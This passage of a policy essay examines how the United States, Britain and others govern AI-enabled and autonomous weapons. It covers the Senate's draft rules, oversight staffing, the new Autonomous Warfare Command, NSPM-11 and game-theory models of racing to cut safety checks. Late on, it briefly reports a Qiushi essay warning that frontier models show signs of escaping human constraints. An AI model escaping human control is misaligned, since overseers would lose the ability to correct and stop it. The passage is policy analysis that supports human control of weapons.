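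Senator Gallego objected that 90 days might be too short to analyse the risks of any changes. He worried, among other things, that a serious incident could lead an allied government to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. The long delay may mean officials are taking the time he wanted, but it also leaves programmes without the guidance they need.

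Just Security argues that the update should cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, because it is unclear where they fall in the current categories. It reads the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon has not said so directly. Projects such as Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually need the senior review.

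### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI while setting conditions on them. It would write the existing senior review into law, so a future secretary could not abolish it with a signature. The systems would have to:

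- allow human supervision, with ways to intervene or terminate;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The directive already calls for some of this, including controls that let operators deactivate functions. The manual-control rule could be difficult to meet because a jammed munition cannot return to manual control. To make compliance possible, the final wording would have to allow the munition to make itself safe instead. The rule on records is more useful, though a neural network has no readable logic to store. A programme could still meet the rule's purpose by keeping the image, the model version, the score and the limits in force at the time.

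The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that one service could learn from another's accidents. As the calculation for the 50 batteries shows, the repository will stay nearly empty if crews expect punishment. Congress could add protection for people who report honest mistakes.

Another provision would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use.

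All of this is committee text. No enacted version appears to have been public by early December 2026, and the House and Senate could still change or remove any of it when they agree on a common bill.

### Too few people for the work

The American offices responsible for these rules are short of staff. On 14 October 2026, the GAO published a report on the Pentagon's responsible AI programme, which began in 2022. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge of the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the programme's 64 tasks (45%) remained incomplete. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials gave priority to other tasks, including guidance on generative AI. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon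 address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

The services and test offices do much of the checking, so an unfinished task does not mean that a particular weapon is unsafe. But having seven out of ten posts empty is hard to reconcile with a plan to bring in new frontier models within 30 days.

The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds. Under the Senate text, that office would have to judge whether autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. If the number of weapons stayed the same, the office could spend only a third as much on each, even before taking on new duties.

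The responsible AI staff belong to the Pentagon's main AI office, which also runs the Maven Smart System. The office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only two leaders. Spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were empty. The Pentagon can withhold names from the public if it has to, but it should give every Maven user a telephone number to call about dangerous faults.

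More responsibility may soon move to an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on 30 September. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, as Peniston reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). Each service would also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. A memo of 30 November, described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets three main dates:

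- by 31 December 2026, consult Congress on the command's authorities;
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander;
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operating capability.

Creating the command requires legislation, but the memo says the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. The Senate committee's draft also calls for a robotics command, responsible for joint training and doctrine.

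A single command could improve control by training and certifying operators to one standard, owning the incident repository and sending inspectors to every service. However, the memo's mission statement covers production, adaptation, combat power and cost, and does not mention control or safety. Hegseth also wants the command to have "service-like authorities". If these include buying weapons, one commander could buy a weapon, write its rules and judge whether units use it properly. The Department of War's earlier *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* avoided part of this problem by giving the manager who oversees drone programmes no authority over how forces use drones in operations. The new command should keep a similar separation, with inspectors who do not report to its commander.

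### Britain's broader rule

The British Ministry of Defence published a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, from weapons to office software, and applies from the first concept until the system leaves service. A British version of Maven would therefore fall under JSP 936 whether or not it counted as part of a weapon, whereas the American senior review applies only to certain autonomous weapons.

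JSP 936 also assigns responsibility more clearly. Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how that organisation applies the rules. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their system, and more serious risks need approval from more senior people. The American directive sorts weapons mainly by autonomy and intended use. The British approach suits the battery better because it would take account of the airliners nearby, even though a crew supervises the gun.

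The British approach also has a weakness, because the team that wants to field a system is the first to assess its risk, and the senior officer belongs to the same organisation as the team. A team that underrates the risk could avoid scrutiny from above. The American rule names three outside officials who must approve any weapon within its scope. A defence organisation could combine the two by using the British coverage to decide which systems need an owner and requiring outside signatures for any system whose failure could kill someone.

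## Why governments might put reliability before speed, and why they might not

Independent approval, surprise inspections and long trials take time, which a rival can use to field its own weapons. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm poorly controlled weapons do and how much a government gains by fielding a weapon sooner.

### The case for reliability first

A weapon that goes out of control is usually closest to the forces that operate it. In October 2007, an automatic anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a South African army exercise at Lohatla and killed nine of the army's soldiers. Allies are often nearby too, as the British Tornado's crew were in 2003.

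Commanders also avoid weapons they do not trust, or alter them without permission. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads because each torpedo cost about $10,000. The torpedo ran roughly ten feet too deep, its magnetic trigger often fired early, and its contact trigger often failed to fire at all. Some submarine captains secretly disabled the magnetic trigger against orders. The Navy did not correct all three faults until the autumn of 1943, so American submarines fought for about 21 months without a dependable torpedo.

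An accident could start a war, although the record is somewhat reassuring. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It killed nobody, Pakistan did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three air force officers. But a single unarmed missile looks like an accident. If 30 armed drones running the same faulty AI model all attacked one airfield, Pakistan would have more reason to think somebody had ordered it.

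The stakes also rise as AI improves, because commanders give better systems more to do. Suppose a planning agent assigns munitions in batches of ten and makes a serious error in one assignment in 1,000. Its successor makes a serious error in only one in 10,000 but assigns munitions in batches of 1,000. The expected number of errors per batch rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and a single fault can misdirect 1,000 munitions instead of ten.

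Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that work, which weakens the case for extra rules. But they have more reason to fix faults that crews encounter every week than one that might cause an airliner to be shot down once in a decade. Even frequent faults can last for years if officials do not want to hear about them, as happened with the Mark 14 torpedo.

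Senator Gallego worries instead that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. Better reliability would not address this concern and might add to it, since leaders would be more tempted to use a dependable weapon than an erratic one.

### The case for speed

In February 2005 Marines in Iraq asked urgently for 1,169 vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect the blast of a roadside bomb. The request stalled in the Marine Corps bureaucracy. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority only in May 2007, after roadside bombs had killed many American troops. Researchers have since disputed whether the vehicles protected troops better than cheaper armoured ones, but that does not excuse the two-year delay. The case applies only partly to AI-enabled weapons, because a vehicle does not choose targets and its crew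 soon notices a fault such as a tendency to roll over.

Small drones now create similar pressure. Defense Secretary Hegseth calls them "the defining threat of our time", and unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that Hegseth told officials in a memo of 5 November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. A spokesperson for the task force had already said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to the same article.

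Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, because otherwise nobody is accountable when a drone gets through while paperwork is pending. But officials who must report every refusal and none of their hasty approvals will learn to approve. The Pentagon should record hasty approvals too, so that whoever waived a test is held accountable if an accident follows. The memo does keep legal review, with completed reviews going to the Pentagon's general counsel.

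Rivals are another reason to hurry. Russia's V2U may already attack targets without a radio link, and a country that waits for perfect evidence of reliability could face such weapons without having comparable ones. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy has to take account of what adversaries are about to bring into battle. If AI also makes fewer mistakes than people do, which nobody has yet shown, delay means that more civilians die, as well as more soldiers.

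### Where testing saves time and where it costs time

Some officials and analysts deny that there is a trade-off between reliability and speed. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets NSPM-11, the White House's June 2026 memorandum, as requiring both speed and safeguards. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technologies quickly and within budget. The report's title suggests that requiring mature technologies could make delivery faster.

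A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose a test takes three weeks and catches 80% of serious faults, and a serious fault that reaches the field puts the weapon out of service for 12 weeks. If p is the probability that the weapon has such a fault, the test saves on average

p × 0.8 × 12 = 9.6p weeks

The test therefore saves more time than it takes if p is above about 31%. It takes three weeks, and saves 4.8 weeks for a new weapon with a 50% chance of a serious fault but only about half a week for a routine update with a 5% chance. The update may still deserve the test because a fault could kill people, even though the test takes more time than it saves. Reliability and speed conflict most over rare, catastrophic faults, because searching for them takes longest and usually finds nothing.

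The right choice also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose engineers find a fault in the transponder check of the fictional counter-drone battery and need a month to repair it. If the base uses the battery during that month, the battery has a 2% chance of shooting down an aircraft with 50 people aboard, or one expected death. The battery stops 98% of hostile drones, while the base's older defences stop 80%, and each drone that gets through kills 0.1 people on average.

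| Hostile drones in the month | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from using the battery unrepaired | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1 | Use it |
| 56 | About 1 | 1 | Either |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | Wait |

A base under heavy attack and a base in peacetime should therefore set different schedules for the same weapon. The base under attack can also do better than either choice in the table by using the battery immediately but requiring the crew to approve every shot, or by grounding crewed aircraft during raids.

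The conflict between speed and reliability is harder to avoid across a whole defence ministry because testers are scarce. While they work on one weapon they cannot test another, so a government that wants both has to pay for more testers.

### Two states that can cut their checks

Competition can push two governments to cut checks that both would rather keep. Suppose two equal states, A and B, each choose between full checks and reduced ones. If only one cuts its checks, it fields its weapons first and gains 4, while the other loses 4. Whenever a state cuts its checks, it also loses 1 from accidents that harm only itself, and both states lose an amount s from accidents that spread, such as a mistaken attack that starts a war.

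Whatever B does, A's gain from cutting its checks is

4 − 1 − s = 3 − s

Each state therefore does better by cutting if s is less than 3. The table gives A's payoff and then B's. In the last column, s is 1, but both states lose another 4 if both cut, because two poorly tested automated forces can trigger each other.

| Choice | Small shared risk (s = 1) | Large shared risk (s = 4) | Extra risk if both cut |
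|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep full checks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A cuts | 2, −5 | −1, −8 | 2, −5 |
| Both cut | −3, −3 | −9, −9 | −7, −7 |

If the shared risk is small, both governments cut their checks and each ends up with a payoff of −3, although each would have had 0 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared risk is large, each government keeps its checks out of self-interest, and they need no treaty.

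In the last column, if B has already cut its checks, A should keep its own, because −5 is better than −7. But each state would prefer to be the one that cuts, so each has a reason to cut early and hope that the other holds back. If both cut at once, they get the worst result in that column. Stopping a race therefore takes more than a general sense that AI is dangerous, because each state has to believe that its own cuts are dangerous even if its rival is careful.

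In the model, the two camps disagree about how large the advantage of fielding first is. Advocates of speed think it is large, while advocates of reliability think it is smaller than it looks because troops work around weapons that fail. If distrust in the field reduced the advantage from 4 to 1.5, cutting checks would no longer benefit a government, even with a small shared risk (1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5). Nobody has measured these quantities, and the advantage probably differs between a jam-resistant drone, which is useful immediately, and targeting software that takes a staff months to learn.

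Governments can change beliefs about the shared risk more easily than the risk itself. If the true value of s is 4 but both states think it is 1, both put speed before reliability. Publishing reports of accidents and near misses could correct that belief, but other information may not help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), a more elaborate model of competing AI developers, shows that teams can take more risk when they know how far ahead their rivals are.

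An agreement to keep full checks would help reduce the small risk that both states share, but neither could easily verify that the other was complying. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether its developer tested the model 300 times or 300,000 times. Each side is therefore likely to assume that the other is skipping checks.

### The current American policy

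NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, is the clearest official attempt to have both speed and reliability. The White House built it on four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models widely available without delay.
- Adaptation: they should use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, chosen to suit its intended use.
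- Assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test it rigorously, and no company or enemy may be able to disable or alter it without the government's approval.
- Accountability: commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for lawful use, and nobody may use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

The administration argues that earlier governments slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy and relied too heavily on single vendors, while competitors deployed AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that the Biden administration's NSM-25 imposed "ideological mandates". It also argues that troops must be able to count on AI "when it matters most". This is the "always" half of the always/never requirement, which the ban on outside interference,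 introduced after the dispute with Anthropic, directly supports. The "never" half depends more on controllability and testing, for which the memorandum's public text sets no numerical limits.

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance included a 2024 framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The prohibition therefore appears to have lapsed, unless other policy or the memorandum's classified annex preserves it. Congress's statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 and the administration's general commitment to the chain of command still stand.

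The memorandum does give officials specific work on assurance.

| Task | Officials responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of War | 3 September |
| Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September |
| Plan computing facilities, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director | 3 September |
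| Write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance, with basic security practices | Secretary of War, director of national intelligence and head of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War, through the head of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October |

By early December there was no public confirmation that officials had met any of these deadlines. They may have met some without public confirmation, since the assurance strategy and the test methods go to White House officials for review before publication, and parts may stay secret.

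Kane and Chaudhry criticise the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. They are partly right. The table shows that several officials have assurance tasks, such as writing a strategy, but no single official is accountable if an unreliable system reaches a unit. The plan for a test range and the development of best practices for reliable and controllable AI both depend on funds from Congress. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day goal for deploying new models to the memorandum, but it comes from the Pentagon's January strategy.

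Other readers disagree about the memorandum's overall direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising speed of adoption. ARI, which advocates stronger AI safeguards in the defence bill, nevertheless praised the attention to talent, secure computing and testing. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The text supports both the praise and the suspicion, because its assurance requirements are broad and real but it leaves their enforcement to documents the public has not seen.

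Official statements about existing policy can also mislead. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 "maintains" that a human operator has always been in the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive has no such requirement. The mistake matters to both camps because it falsely reassures the public and could discourage developers from proposing weapons that the policy allows.

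### What rivals have agreed

States have made more promises about nuclear weapons than about conventional ones, and no treaty specifically requires human control of either.

| Commitment | What it covers | Support | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | Three nuclear states | Political |
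| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | Political |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command systems that include AI | 115 to 8 in committee, with 44 abstentions | Recommendation |
| Review conference on conventional weapons, November 2026 | A mandate to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons | Consensus | No rules on weapons yet |

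In 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said this together, but they did not define control or set up inspections. The 2022 wording is better because it also covers the information behind a decision. If a model mistook a flock of birds for a missile, its warning could lead a president to make a terrible mistake, yet this would comply with the 2024 statement because the president still made the decision. Britain separately promised in 2022 to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. Russia does not appear to have made such an explicit public commitment.

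The UN resolution called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI, and for nuclear states to affirm this in their national policies. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November 2025, and the full Assembly adopted it the next month by a similar margin. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, voted against it. Their votes show that they did not want the Assembly to write the rule, but not necessarily that they favored automated launch, since the United States had already accepted human control in its own statements.

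On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, meeting in Geneva, failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia could block a mandate most participants wanted because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs such weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters, though JURIST notes that the 98 include states merely open to negotiating.

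The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Even a binding text would apply only to states that joined it, and an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons might not cover targeting software.

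The wording of existing policies would not help verification. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, Britain uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Like the American wording, these phrases give an inspector no number to check. China told the Geneva meetings in 2022 that it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, whose features include full autonomy and no means of termination. If a weapon must have all the listed features to count as unacceptable, adding a stop button would exempt it, even if the button rarely worked.

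China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. These statements are mildly encouraging because, in the race model, a rival that believes in the shared risk is less likely to cut its checks. But they concern AI in general and do not commit the Chinese armed forces to a test, a limit or a delay.

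### Four tests of a real priority

Every government says that it wants reliable weapons, so its statements are weak evidence of priority. Four things are harder to fake.

| Test | What would pass | American public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One official who answers for command reliability and can refuse a weapon | Several officials share the tasks in NSPM-11, and others sign the senior review of some weapons |
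| Budget | A protected sum that grows with the number of weapons to check | NSPM-11 provides no money, and the Pentagon has asked to cut its operational test office |
| Published standard | Limits and test methods that an outsider could apply | NSPM-11 defines four properties without thresholds, and its standard test methods are not public |
| A system delayed for failing | A weapon that officials held back because it did not meet the standard | No publicly known case under the senior review |

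Speed does better than reliability on the first test. Vincent reported that two officials, Owen West and Max Strasiser, lead the project to set up Autonomous Warfare Command, report directly to the defence secretary and have set dates for the project's main steps in an internal memo. Nobody with comparable access has the job of making sure that the new command's weapons can be stopped.

A published standard also has little effect if programmes ignore it. Officials told the GAO that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

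The delay is the most telling test, because it requires a government to give up something it wants. There is a precedent from nuclear weapons. In June 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the Air Force to take the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile, off bombers standing on alert, because experts feared what its warhead might do in a fire. He did this even though no SRAM-A had detonated by accident and the Cold War was not formally over. A government could pass the same test today by announcing that it had held back an AI-enabled weapon and saying which requirement the weapon failed and who made the decision. It could do so without revealing anything useful to an enemy.
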